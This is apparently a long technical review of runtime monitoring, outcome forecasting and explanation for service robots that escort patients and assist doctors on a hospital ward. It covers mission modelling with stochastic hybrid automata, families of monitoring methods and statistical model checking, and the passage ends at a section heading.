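# Runtime monitoring and predictive explanation for robots that work with people

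## What it means to monitor, forecast and explain a mission shared by people and robots

In runtime monitoring, software observes a system, such as a program, vehicle or robot, while it operates and reports whether stated conditions hold. The review *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots* (2025) describes mobile hospital robots that carry medications, intravenous fluids, laboratory samples and surgical instruments. Some research robots also escort patients. A monitor for such a robot has to track the people too, because the outcome may depend more on how fast a patient walks than on the robot's motors. Some monitors also predict the outcome while the mission is under way and tell the people concerned which factors influence the prediction. A group at the Politecnico di Milano, with a colleague at the University of Bergamo, has combined monitoring, prediction and explanation,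 using a single hospital example.

### A hospital mission

In *Architecting Explainable Service Robots*, Bersani, Camilli and colleagues describe a robot's mission in a hospital ward. The robot meets a patient at the entrance and escorts them to the waiting room. A doctor then leads the robot to the storage room to fetch medical equipment for the visit, and the robot carries it to the analysis room, following the doctor. Finally, the robot returns for the patient and takes them to the analysis room. The mission succeeds if all four services finish within a time limit, which the group varied between 250 and 700 seconds.

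Many things can upset this plan. In *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios*, Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues (2023) catalogued what the people in it might do. The patient may ignore the robot's instruction to start walking, stop halfway, come too close to the robot, or faint, which becomes more likely as fatigue builds up. The doctor may keep the robot waiting while busy with another task. The battery may also run out. Even without such events, small delays may use up the available time.

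Lestingi and colleagues simulated a formal model of the ward to see how much each kind of trouble matters. With everyone behaving normally, the mission finished within 700 seconds about 80% of the time. This fell to about 25% with a patient in critical health and about 55% with an inattentive patient. A busy doctor caused a 50% drop. The team chose the error rates themselves because they lacked data on real behaviour, so these numbers show how strongly the modelled outcome responds to assumptions about people and can't be used to estimate how often each problem would occur in a real ward.

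### Three questions about a running mission

A nurse watching the robot might ask whether anything is wrong at this moment, such as whether the robot is moving too fast or is closer to the patient than the rules allow. In *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) describe monitors that check a robot's distance and speed near people, which they tried out in an automated-manufacturing competition. Developers estimate before deployment that the robot will keep its distance, and the monitor checks whether it does, using only a current reading and a limit.

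To forecast how a mission will probably end, a monitor needs a predictive model as well as current readings. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a drone that must finish its job and fly home. A monitor that checks only current battery consumption will raise the alarm too late for the drone to get back. A monitor that also uses a model of how the battery will discharge warns while there is still time to turn round.

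Explaining a forecast means giving the reason for it. In a worked example from *Towards Better Trust in Human-Machine Teaming through Explainable Dependability*, by Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, the software estimates the probability of failure at 0.99 and identifies the patient's tendency to disobey instructions as the main reason. The probability alone gives a doctor little to act on, but a doctor who also knows the reason could ask a nurse to walk with the patient.

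It is tempting to think that a sufficiently careful record of the mission so far would answer the second question along with the first. It cannot, and the way the Milan group writes down success shows why. Their condition, slightly simplified, is

◇≤τ (s₁ ∧ s₂ ∧ s₃ ∧ s₄)

where each s stands for one completed service, τ is the time limit, and the diamond means "at some moment within that limit". Suppose τ is 700 seconds and the robot has completed two services after 400. Everything in the log is compatible with a finish at 650 seconds. It is equally compatible with a patient who sits down at 500 seconds and refuses to get up. Software that consults only the log has to return "undecided", and it will go on doing so until the fourth service is complete or the time is up, when the answer no longer helps anybody. A rule such as "the robot never comes within half a metre of a person" behaves differently,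 since a single bad reading proves a violation on the spot.

Information beyond the log of past positions can sometimes settle a mission's outcome before time runs out. In one version of the scenario, the robot has a top speed of 0.26 metres per second. If it has 30 metres left to cover in 100 seconds, it can travel at most 26 metres, so the mission will fail. The top speed is already part of a model, because it limits what can happen next, which a log of past positions does not do. It is easy to model because it stays fixed. How long a tired patient will rest varies from person to person and from day to day, so the monitor can give only probabilities for it.

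### Mission, forecast, factor, explanation

Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues point out in *Specification, Stochastic Modeling and Analysis of Interactive Service Robotic Applications* that robotics has no standard definition of "mission". They use the word for a sequence of interaction patterns, such as a person following or leading the robot, that the robot carries out in a known layout. More generally, a human-robot mission is a sequence of tasks that one or more robots and people must complete together, usually within a time limit.

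Papers differ on whether a mission that runs out of time has failed. In the journal version of that paper, Lestingi, Zerla and Bersani (2023) count a mission as failed only if the robot's battery is flat or a person is fully exhausted. A mission that runs out of time has neither succeeded nor failed, so the probabilities of success and failure need not add up to one. The group's papers on explanation require success within the time limit, so a late mission counts as a failure. Comparing two monitors requires knowing which definition each one uses, because the other 20% in a forecast of "80% likely to succeed" may represent stranded robots or only late missions.

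A forecast is a monitor's estimate, made during the mission, of how the mission will end. It uses sensor data about the actual patient and trip, and it can change as the trip goes on. The 80% in the simulations above is not a forecast, because it was estimated at the design stage for an assumed patient and doctor.

It takes in factors, which are measurable properties of a person, robot or setting that may affect the outcome. Bersani and colleagues list a dozen for the hospital mission, besides the time limit. Walking speed ranges from 30 to 100 centimetres per second and battery charge from 11.1 to 12.4 volts. Health is "healthy", "sick" or "unsteady", and a person's attitude to instructions is "focused", "nominal" or "inattentive". Some factors belong to the robot's controller, such as the distance at which the robot stops to let a person catch up. A few factors can't be measured directly.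 For example, somebody must assign the label "inattentive" or infer it from behaviour, and any mistake carries over into the forecast.

Bersani and colleagues adopt a definition of explanation that specifies what needs explaining, to whom, and in what context. An explanation is good if it enables any representative of the intended audience to understand the thing being explained. A doctor may want to know what is tiring the patient, and the answer should leave out controller settings, which mean nothing to a doctor. A system administrator may want to know what affects the chance of success, and for that reader the settings are the most useful part. One mission can therefore require several explanations. The researchers judged their explanations themselves and have not yet tested whether doctors or administrators understand them.

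### Injury and mission failure

A mission can fail without anyone being hurt, as when the patient reaches the analysis room three minutes late, and it can count as a success even if the robot ran over the doctor's foot on the way. Preventing injury is the job of protective functions, the safety-rated controls that slow or stop a robot near a person, and a high probability of mission success does not show whether they work. In their hospital model, Lestingi and colleagues treat each person and each robot as a single point and assume that the robot's own software avoids collisions, so the model cannot estimate how likely a collision is.

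The two kinds of trouble still affect each other. In the study of human errors, a patient who gets too close to the robot is told to walk more slowly. Obeying delays the mission, which fails if the delay grows too long. A patient who ignores the instruction, or speeds up again too soon, may collide with the robot, which also makes the mission fail.

The controller makes a patient rest once fatigue passes a set maximum. Bersani and colleagues found that the predicted chance of finishing on time rose almost in a straight line with that maximum, and they suggested that an administrator set it at 80%, the top of the range they had tried. That setting makes sense for finishing on time, but in the model of human errors, the risk of fainting grows with fatigue. An administrator who tunes the robot only for completed missions may end up with more exhausted patients, so a monitor for this ward ought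 to report expected fatigue alongside the chance of success.

### Teammates, supervisors and bystanders

The patient and the doctor are the robot's teammates because the mission cannot finish unless they do their part. An administrator who watches from a desk and steps in when something looks wrong is a supervisor. A visitor walking down the corridor is a bystander and has no stake in the mission.

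Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, use a rescue drone to illustrate the difference between supervising a robot and teaming with it. The drone could drop a flotation device to someone in the water. With a human "in the loop", it waits for a person to dispatch it and requests input on particular tasks. With a human "on the loop", it may start the delivery by itself, and a person can cancel. In a team, the drone and the rescuers combine their information before deciding. For example, a falling float could get in the way of a boat that is about to reach the victim, and the rescuers may know about the boat before the drone detects it.

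Bystanders are hard to forecast because a robot knows little about them. A hospital robot may have a patient's age and state of health on file, but it knows only what its sensors pick up in a few seconds about a visitor in the corridor, so a forecast has to treat what the visitor does largely as chance. *Interpretable Run-Time Prediction and Planning in Co-Robotic Environments* (2021) presents a robot that predicts whether it is about to interfere with an oncoming person, explains the prediction and finds a correction to its path. The work responds to the complaint that many robots treat the people around them as stationary obstacles and leave them to do all the adjusting.

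These roles can change within minutes. The doctor is a teammate while leading the robot to the storage room, but becomes a supervisor when a warning arrives and someone must decide whether to send a colleague instead.

### The loop around the monitor

A forecast is useful only if it leads to action. The MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge) is the standard description of how a system turns observations into changes of behaviour. In the hospital, the monitoring phase collects positions, battery voltage and the patient's fatigue. The analysis phase, which includes forecasting mission failure, determines whether the current or predicted state calls for a change. The planning phase selects the change, such as a rest stop now and a shorter route afterwards, and the execution phase carries it out. All four phases use the shared knowledge, which contains the map,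 the list of services and models of how the system behaves.

This scheme gives people no role. Cleland-Huang and colleagues observe that a feedback loop exists largely to remove people from the control of the machine, and their 2022 extension puts them back into every phase. Monitoring gathers data on people's goals, workload and response times as well as on the machine. People also take part in the analysis, using displays that must refresh continually because a snapshot is out of date within seconds. They help with the planning, and people and machines both carry out the plan. The knowledge store gains models for keeping people informed, such as one that ranks alerts so that an operator sees the urgent ones first.

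When a human and a machine plan together, they may act against each other, a hazard that full autonomy lacks. Cleland-Huang and colleagues cite the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which automated software kept pushing the aircraft's nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. A milder conflict could occur in the ward if the robot told the patient to rest while the doctor signalled them to keep going. The team's simple remedy is to detect such a cycle of opposing actions and reduce the machine's autonomy until a human restores it.

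In their follow-up paper, *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment*, Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues (2024) argue that people and drones must be aware of each other. One of the models they add estimates the human's mental load, so that a drone can choose whether to ask for help or decide alone. The team has run several of its models in simulation or on real drones. However, all the examples come from its own emergency-response system, and a hospital with frail patients may need different models.

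*Proactive self-adaptation and assurance of explainable Human–Machine Teaming* (Scandurra, 2026), which the hospital group wrote with the Milan researchers, presents a framework that forecasts a mission's outcome, explains it and then adjusts the mission if the prospects look poor.

### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

Cleland-Huang and colleagues tie the phases of their loop to the three levels of situational awareness described by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. A person first perceives the relevant facts, then understands what they mean together, and then projects what will happen next. For example, the doctor in the ward perceives from a screen that the patient has been standing still for 40 seconds and that the robot has stopped nearby. The doctor then understands that the patient is worn out and that the robot is waiting for them, and projects that at this rate the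 two will not reach the analysis room in time.

A forecast supplies the third level, projection, for a doctor who is too busy to work out arrival times. But someone who receives a projection without the understanding beneath it can only accept the number or ignore it, and cannot tell when it rests on a faulty sensor or a wrong label. If an explanation names the patient's fatigue as the main factor, the doctor can check this by looking at the patient.

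## Choosing a method: what surveys of the research have catalogued

A developer who wants the ward robot to forecast its missions and explain the forecasts can choose from many published methods, but they are spread across several fields. *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) reviews one large group, methods for a robot to estimate how well it can do a given task in given conditions. The survey considers teams whose human members may know little about how the machine works but still have to decide when to rely on it.

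Conlon and colleagues sort the algorithms into test-based, learning-based and knowledge-based types, but the types overlap. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) earlier described a robot on a simulated delivery task that uses a quick statistical test to compare its observations with its model's predictions and decide when to reassess its chances of success. This method needs both a test and a model, so it could fit more than one type. A developer also can't tell from the type what data the method needs or how long it takes to run.

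### Different words for the same work

The survey describes research on self-assessment as dispersed across artificial intelligence, robotics and human factors. Work on forecasting monitors is even more scattered. Specialists in runtime verification, who check running systems against formal rules, call forecasting "prediction". Researchers on self-adaptive systems treat it as part of the analysis phase of the MAPE-K loop. The self-assessment community uses the terms "competency" and "outcome assessment", and explainable robotics has a separate literature in which forecasts rarely appear. Searching with one field's terms will therefore miss much of the work in the others.

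Reviewers also have to work around varied terminology. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) includes a systematic search for work on robots that use the Robot Operating System, a common software platform. The search string combined about a dozen spellings and synonyms, from "runtime assurance" to "in-vivo testing", but did not include "self-assessment". The search led to 16 studies of runtime verification, nine of testing in the field and one of both. In *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026) studied ways of adapting behaviour trees, the tree-shaped programs that many robots use to select their next action. The terminology varied so much that they avoided the names of techniques and searched for any word beginning with "adapt" or "evol". Their corpus contains 31 studies, and they don't assume it is complete.

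### What counts as prediction

The fullest catalogue of monitoring tools comes from runtime verification. *A taxonomy for classifying runtime verification tools* (Falcone, Krstić and colleagues, 2021) classifies 60 tools, up from 20 in an earlier version. The tools' developers classified most of the new entries themselves. The taxonomy has seven main concepts: the specification, the monitor, its deployment, its reaction, the trace (the recorded sequence of observations), its interference with the system, and the application area.

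Falcone and colleagues' distinction between anticipation and prediction is the most useful part for a forecasting monitor. Anticipation uses only the rule itself, which is enough to report a breach of the half-metre rule. Mission forecasts need prediction, which uses a model of the system to work out possible futures and evaluate them.

"Predictive" also has a second meaning in this field. It can also describe a monitor that looks for errors that would have appeared if a program's parallel operations had run in a different order. This helps find software bugs, but it doesn't help estimate when a patient will arrive.

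Soundness and impartiality, two qualities that this community wants in a monitor, also fit forecasts poorly. A sound monitor never gives an incorrect output, but one failed mission doesn't make a forecast of an 80% chance of success incorrect. An impartial monitor never gives outputs that contradict each other over time, but an alarm that comes on when the patient sits down and clears when they get up may be working correctly.

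*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) covers robots whose controllers are neural networks and compares verification techniques by how well they scale. Exhaustive checking of a simplified, discrete model is the most formal technique and scales worst. Reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system can get into, scales moderately well. Many tools still handle only fairly simple networks, while the best robot controllers now use transformers and diffusion models. Manganaris and colleagues expect the field to give up some of its strong guarantees in return for methods that work on such systems.

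A growing number of methods detect failures in these robots, but only some try to predict them. The monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) detects failures only as they occur. *ReAP* (2026) adds a predictor that estimates risk from the actions a robot is about to take, and in several examples the predictor raises an alarm before the detector does.

Published accuracy figures can blur this difference. *EgoOddball* (2026) shows that early-warning accuracy can look too good when the outcome of an attempt affects how long the monitor watches it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) compares results in simulation and on a physical robot. In simulation, failed attempts ran on to the step limit, so about 65% of their frames came after things had gone wrong. On the robot, where an operator stepped in early, only 9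 to 14% did, or about two seconds. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the monitor scored 0.86 to 1.00 at ranking failures above successes in simulation but only 0.60 to 0.70 on the robot, even with equally few attempts to learn from. A buyer comparing monitors needs to know how much of each failure the monitor had already seen.

### What counts as explanation

In runtime verification, an explanation is usually part of the recorded execution. Falcone and colleagues give the example of the part of the trace that led to the verdict. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) lists AMT 2.0, a tool with a "trace diagnostics" function of this kind. In the ward, it might identify the four seconds when the robot stood too close to the patient. An engineer can use this explanation, but it describes something that has already happened.

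In *Explainable Agents and Robots*, Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) collected 303 papers and kept 62 for review, all from 2008 to 2018. Tasks shared by robots and people made up 29% of the application scenarios, robot navigation 20% and health care 5%. Many of the papers were conceptual, lacked an evaluation or used fairly simple scenarios. Few adapted the explanation to the person or the context.

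The best-known review of explainable robots, by Anjomshoae and colleagues, includes only work in which a robot or software agent explains its own behaviour, such as why it chose one corridor over another. It excludes "data-driven" explanation, which identifies the inputs responsible for a model's output. A monitor's explanation is data-driven when it identifies the patient's fatigue as the main reason for a poor forecast, so the review offers little on explaining forecasts.

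Later reviews have kept much of this focus. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, start from the kinds of explainability in machine learning and then ask what an explanation is when a robot gives it. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots*, searched for work from 2016 to 2020 and grouped it by whether the agent makes decisions by planning with a model of the world, reacting directly to events, or mixing the two. They also separate explanations that follow the agent's actual reasoning from those constructed afterwards. This distinction matters when a monitor gives a plausible reason, since that reason may have been constructed afterwards.

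*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) pays more attention to the audience. It distinguishes end users without specialised knowledge, technically skilled operators such as pilots, developers and technicians, and regulators and insurers. In the ward, the patient and the doctor would both belong to the first group, since medical training doesn't help much with understanding robots. Tailoring explanations to individuals remains difficult. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes studies of software that adjusts explanations to a user's type, preferences or performance, but points out that none of them involved robots.

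### Prediction and explanation together

None of these surveys treats forecasting a mission's outcome and explaining the forecast as one problem. Conlon and colleagues come closest, because they cover algorithms that estimate a robot's competency and communicate it to people, but these estimates need not include reasons.

Plans for future research also treat the two topics separately. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research agenda to 2030, organised by the stages of software development and by two technologies, digital twins and AI. A digital twin is a model of a particular physical system that is kept up to date with live data. The agenda links fault prediction to digital twins and explainability to AI components, and lists them as separate challenges. It also adopts MAPLE-K, an extended MAPE-K loop with a step that checks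 whether a planned change is safe before the robot carries it out. If a poor forecast led the ward robot to plan a shorter route, this step would check that the route was suitable for an unsteady patient.

The revised agenda also orders the challenges in requirements engineering by dependency. Finding out what the people involved need comes first, and updating requirements safely while the robot is running comes near the end.

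*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) offers some help with that first step. The team selected 14 of 72 standards, reports and papers and extracted 361 requirements from them. They sorted these into six categories and 21 subcategories, then tested the taxonomy on another 448 requirements, of which 412 (92%) fitted. Detecting a tired operator comes under "team performance monitoring", while a decision aid that explains its reasoning comes under "communication and decision support". The designer of a forecasting monitor needs the requirements under both headings. In one example worth copying, the decision aid alerts the human when it has too little data to make a recommendation.

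Reviews of digital twins for human-robot collaboration tend to be tied to an industry. For example, *A state-of-the-art review of digital twin-enabled human-robot collaboration* (Fu, Antwi Afari and colleagues, 2025) covers smart energy management. That setting is very different from a hospital corridor with patients in it, so a hospital would have to work out for itself what applies.

### Six families of method

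Because the surveys divide the field in incompatible ways, comparing methods by what they need and what they produce is more practical. The simplest methods check rules against the current trace. These checks can run continuously, but they usually do not determine how the mission will end.

Reachability analysis works out every state the robot and the people could reach, given limits on how they move. It gives strong guarantees over short periods. For example, the ward robot moves at up to 0.26 metres per second, and a patient might walk at up to 1 metre per second. If they start two metres apart, they cannot touch within one second, because together they can cover at most 1.26 metres. Over ten seconds they could cover 12.6 metres, and the analysis can rule out very little because it has to allow for a patient who walks straight at the robot.

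Probabilities help here, because they give unlikely behaviour less weight. One approach is to solve a probabilistic model at runtime. Suppose the patient has stopped to rest, and the model puts the chance that they walk on unaided at 0.7 and the chance that they need a nurse at 0.3. If the mission succeeds with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, its chance of success now is

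0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

A solver does this for every state in the model. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) calculates several indicators of a robot's confidence using related models in which the robot also chooses between actions. The difficulty is the number of states, since a model that tracks just six quantities at ten levels each has a million.

Simulated rollouts estimate the probability of success without solving the whole model. The monitor copies the current situation into a simulator, plays the rest of the mission many times with random variation, and counts the successes. The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the probability of success and n is the number of runs. At p = 0.8, a hundred runs give a standard error of 4 percentage points and four hundred give 2, so halving it takes four times as much computing. The standard error doesn't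 account for inaccuracies in the simulator. If the simulated patient walks faster than the real one, more runs will reduce the standard error but won't correct the estimate.

With a surrogate predictor, most of that work happens before the mission. Developers run the slow simulation or verification for many combinations of factors, such as walking speed and battery charge, and train a fast model to predict the results. During the mission, the monitor only has to feed the current values into the model. The model reproduces any mistakes in the simulation and adds some of its own, especially for combinations unlike those in its training data.

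Assumption tracking assesses whether a robot can succeed by checking how well the assumptions behind its decision-making algorithms still hold (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023). It does not require simulating the future. The ward robot's software might assume, for instance, that the floor is clear and that the patient follows within two metres. If the patient keeps dropping behind, the robot can lower its estimate of success without a model of the cause.

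The costs in the table are typical ones, and a very large rule set or a very small simulator could reverse the order.

| Family | Input needed | Output | Time horizon | Cost at runtime | Guarantee | Form of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checks on the current trace | Sensor log and written rules | Satisfied, violated or undecided | Up to the present | Low | Correct for what the log records | The part of the log that broke the rule |
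| Reachability analysis | Current state and limits on movement | Whether a bad state is possible | Usually seconds | Moderate to high | Covers all behaviour within the assumed limits | A possible path to the bad state |
| Probabilistic model solved at runtime | Current state and probabilities of each change | Calculated probability of success | Whole mission | High for large models | Exact for the model, apart from rounding | The states and changes that contribute most to failure |
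| Surrogate predictor | Current factors, plus earlier simulation results for training | Estimated probability of success | Whole mission | Low | None of its own, only measured error against the reference model | A ranking of factors |
| Simulated rollouts | Current state and a simulator that includes people | Share of runs that succeed | Whole mission | High, rising with the number of runs | A statistical margin of error for the simulator | Examples of failed runs |
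| Assumption tracking | A list of assumptions the robot can check | Assessment of the ability to succeed | Current task | Low to moderate | None about the outcome | The assumption that no longer holds |

A monitor can combine several of these methods. The event-triggered delivery robot, for example, uses a simple test to decide when a more computationally demanding assessment is worth running.

### Speed, people and audience

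How quickly a monitor must respond depends on how its output will be used. *RoboMonitor* (2026), a learned monitor that caught 15 of 18 failures in trials on a real robot, takes 180 to 200 milliseconds to process each set of observations. In 200 milliseconds, the ward robot travels about 5 centimetres and a patient walking briskly about 20. That delay hardly matters if the warning calls a nurse to help, and even rollouts lasting ten seconds would be acceptable. It matters a great deal when the robot is about to touch someone, so the protective functions should handle that case without waiting for a forecast.

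The choice of method also depends on whether a usable model of the people exists. Rollouts, probabilistic models and surrogates all need one, and in the hospital study the researchers had to choose the rates of human error themselves. A ward with no data on how its patients walk, rest and respond to instructions would do better to start with rule checks and assumption tracking, and collect the data as it goes. Reachability analysis can work with just a maximum walking speed, but its answers are then very cautious. Even when a model exists, its assumptions are worth tracking, because the forecast becomes unreliable if a patient stops behaving like the simulated one.

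Finally, the choice of method depends on who has to understand the explanation. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes how a supervisor who misjudges a robot may push it beyond what it can do, then become reluctant to use it at all after an unexpected failure. An engineer investigating such a failure can work with a trace or a failed simulation run. A doctor deciding whether to send a nurse is helped more by a factor or a broken assumption, described in ordinary words. The doctor can use "the patient is tiring" but not "transition 14 has probability 0.3", even if both come from the same model.

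## Modelling the mission and the people in it

A model of the ward has to describe what the robot and the people do and define what counts as a successful mission. No program can compute the probability that the ward robot will "help the doctor and look after the patient", although that is a reasonable aim. The Milan group's hospital model shows how many decisions a designer has to make before a program can compute a probability of success.

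### From an aim to a property

The designer starts by breaking the mission into services. Lestingi and colleagues provide six patterns for how a person and robot interact during a service. The person may follow the robot, lead it, wait while it fetches something, race it to a resource such as an emergency kit, help it with a door or lift, or receive close assistance such as feeding. The designer writes one line per service, giving the pattern, the person and the destination, and software translates the lines into a formal model. The team collected 41 descriptions of service-robot applications, judged 27 to be within the framework's scope, and found that the patterns could express 24 of those. The other three involved exoskeletons or mental support, such as comforting children.

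Each service then needs a test for completion. When the doctor leads the robot to the storage room, the service is complete once the doctor is close to the destination and the robot is close to the doctor. "Close" means within the distance the person walks between two sensor readings, which is one metre for a doctor walking at 1 metre per second with one reading per second.

With a true-or-false value s for each service, the aim becomes the success condition from the first section, that all four services are complete within τ seconds:

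ψ = ◇≤τ (s₁ ∧ s₂ ∧ s₃ ∧ s₄)

The condition ψ is written in metric temporal logic, which adds operators with time limits, such as "eventually, within τ", to ordinary logic. Without the limit, a robot that completed the mission would satisfy ψ however long it took. A single run of the mission either satisfies ψ or doesn't, but because people vary, the designer asks for P(ψ), the probability that a random run of the model satisfies ψ.

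The group also computes the patient's expected maximum fatigue:

E[≤τ](max: F)

Here F is fatigue, from 0 (fully rested) to 1 (exhausted). The software finds the highest value of F in each run up to time τ and averages these peaks. The average can be moderate even if the patient collapses in some runs. For example, two runs that peak at 0.2 and 1.0 have the same average as two that both peak at 0.6, but the patient collapses in the run that reaches 1.0. A designer worried about collapse should also compute P(◇≤τ F ≥ 1), the probability that fatigue reaches its maximum by time τ.

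Before training a predictor, the group turns P(ψ) into a yes-or-no label. In their paper on trust, Bersani and colleagues count a combination of factors as successful if the lower end of the estimated range for P(ψ) is above a threshold that the user picks. With a threshold of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.84 ± 0.05, the lower end is 0.79, so the combination counts as a failure even though about 84 in 100 such missions would finish on time. A predictor trained on these labels estimates whether the chance of success clears the threshold, so a doctor who reads a 0.99 probability of failure needs to know that it does not mean 99 in 100 such missions would fail.

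### Modes, equations and chance

The group builds its model from stochastic hybrid automata. Each automaton has a set of modes, equations for the quantities that change continuously within a mode, and rules, some of them probabilistic, for switching between modes. Lestingi and colleagues illustrate this with a heated room whose thermostat is either on or off. While it is off, the temperature T falls at the rate T/R, where R is a constant. When T reaches a lower limit, the thermostat switches on and signals the room's automaton, which changes mode at the same instant. T then changes at the rate θ − T/R, where θ is the heating strength. The window is open or closed with known probabilities, and θ is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean depends on whether the window is open.

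*Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) applies this to a robot leading a patient along a corridor, using three automata for the robot, its battery and the patient. The robot's modes include idle, starting, moving, stopping and recharging. Its speed rises steadily in "starting", stays constant in "moving" and falls steadily in "stopping". With an acceleration of 50 centimetres per second squared, it reaches its top speed of 65 centimetres per second in 1.3 seconds, after travelling 42 centimetres. The battery drains quickly from 100% to 80%, slowly down to 20%, and quickly again to zero, when it signals the robot to stop permanently. The patient is idle, walking or passed out, and starts walking when the robot signals that it is starting to move.

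Fatigue follows two curves, which the group's 2023 journal paper gives in this form:

walking: F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−λt)

resting: F = F₀e^(−ρt)

F₀ is the fatigue at the start of the current walk or rest, t is the time since then, and λ and ρ are the rates of tiring and recovery. With both rates at 0.005 per second, a rested patient's fatigue reaches 0.39 after 100 seconds of walking, drops to 0.24 after 100 seconds of rest, and rises to 0.54 after another 100 seconds of walking. The rate of change printed in the paper has F₀ where the derivative has 1 − F₀, which would mean that a fully rested person never tires, so anyone rebuilding the model should derive the rate from these curves. The walking curve approaches 1 but never reaches it, getting to 0.99 after about 15 minutes at this rate, so the program has to treat a value just below 1 as exhaustion.

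The robot in the corridor did not account for fatigue. The chance that the patient would pass out while the robot was moving was negligible for the first five minutes but exceeded 90% after two hours. The team concluded that the robot needed a controller that monitors fatigue, and later versions include one as a separate automaton. This controller starts an escort only if the patient is nearby and rested enough and the battery has enough charge. It stops the escort if the patient falls too far behind or if fatigue or charge crosses a limit. The hospital mission therefore has five automata, for the patient, the doctor, the robot, the battery and the controller. The robot always follows the controller's commands, but the people may not.

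### How the model represents a patient

A modelled person has an age group, a state of health, a walking speed and a "free will" profile. Age and health together determine the average and spread of the rates λ and ρ. The software draws a new rate every time the person starts to walk or rest, because laboratory studies found that these rates vary between people and between one person's bouts of exertion. But the draws are independent, so the model can't represent someone who is consistently frailer than others of their age group and state of health. If a patient tires unusually fast on the way to the waiting room, the software still makes a fresh draw for the walk to the analysis room. A good forecast should predict that the second walk will be similar to the first, as a nurse who had watched the first would.

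Each person in the model walks at a constant speed. In the journal paper's hospital mission, this is 40 centimetres per second for the patient and 100 for the doctor. The patient keeps the same pace until they stop, however tired they get. Real patients often slow down before they stop, which would delay the mission without triggering any of the model's events.

The free-will profile determines how the person responds to the controller and how often they act on impulse. When the controller tells a patient to start or stop walking, the patient obeys with a fixed probability. At every sensor reading, the software also generates a random number, and a high enough value makes the patient start or stop without being told. If the chance of an impulsive stop is 1% per reading and readings come once a second, the chance of at least one stop during a 60-second walk is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Doubling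 the sensor rate to two readings a second would make the patient act on impulse about twice as often, unless the chance per reading were halved.

"Focused", "nominal" and "inattentive" are labels for different settings of these numbers. Bersani and colleagues' paper on trust calls the profiles "dutiful", "obedient" and "disobedient". With either set of names, the model represents only how often the person fails to comply, not why. A patient might ignore the robot because they are deaf, confused, in pain or unable to understand its language, and a nurse would handle each case differently. A doctor who reads "inattentive" may assume a cause that nobody has established.

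The profile also stays the same during the mission, so a modelled patient never becomes less cooperative when tired or more cooperative after getting used to the robot. Lestingi and colleagues suggest adding heart rate, stress and patience. Their later study of human errors extends the model with mistakes whose likelihood the designer can adjust.

The evidence behind the numbers is uneven. In the 2020 study, the team assumed the rate of 0.005. For the later hospital example, Bersani and colleagues report that they set the fatigue parameters using experiments with real people, and they cite Kang and Dingwell's *Differential Changes with Age in Multiscale Entropy of Electromyography Signals* (2016). That study recorded electrical signals from four leg muscles while 17 young and 18 older adults walked on a treadmill for five minutes, at 80% to 120% of their preferred speed, to find out whether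 the signals become less complex with age. Such recordings can help estimate how quickly muscles tire, but the study compared age groups, so it can't show how much faster a sick or unsteady patient tires than a healthy one.

The free-will settings have even less support. Lestingi and colleagues justify the random choices by citing philosophical work on the compatibility of free will and randomness. That work may be a reason to use chance, but it gives no indication of how often a patient on a ward ignores a robot.

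### How many simulations are enough

Fatigue, position and charge vary continuously, so a program can't check every possible state. Statistical model checking instead works like the simulated rollouts described earlier, and takes the share of N random runs that satisfy ψ as its estimate of P(ψ). Hoeffding's inequality gives a value of N that is always large enough:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, both are 0.05. Then ln(2/0.05) is 3.689, and dividing by 2 × 0.0025 gives 737.8, so the designer needs 738 runs. Reducing the error to 0.01 raises this to 18,445, because a fivefold gain in precision takes 25 times as many runs. Raising the confidence to 99% instead, with the error still at 0.05, takes only 1,060 runs.

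The bound holds whatever the true probability is, so it requires more runs than necessary when nearly all of them end the same way. Uppaal, the tool the group uses, recalculates a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval as results come in and stops once the interval extends no more than 0.05 either side of its centre. In a set of simple test missions, this took between 29 and 395 runs, with the most needed when the probability was close to a half. Twenty-nine runs are enough if they all succeed. If the true probability were only 0.9, there would be a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of 29 successes in a row. After 29 successes, the tool reports the range from 0.9 to 1 as 0.95 ± 0.05, which a reader could mistake for one failure in every 20 runs. The usual guarantee for a Clopper–Pearson interval assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance, so it does not carry over when the tool stops early.

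For the full hospital mission, one estimate took between 16 and 59 minutes on a four-core computer. The slowest estimate would take about a day with an error of 0.01. The mission lasts under seven minutes in most runs, so the group relies on a surrogate predictor.

### The doctor's requirement and the administrator's

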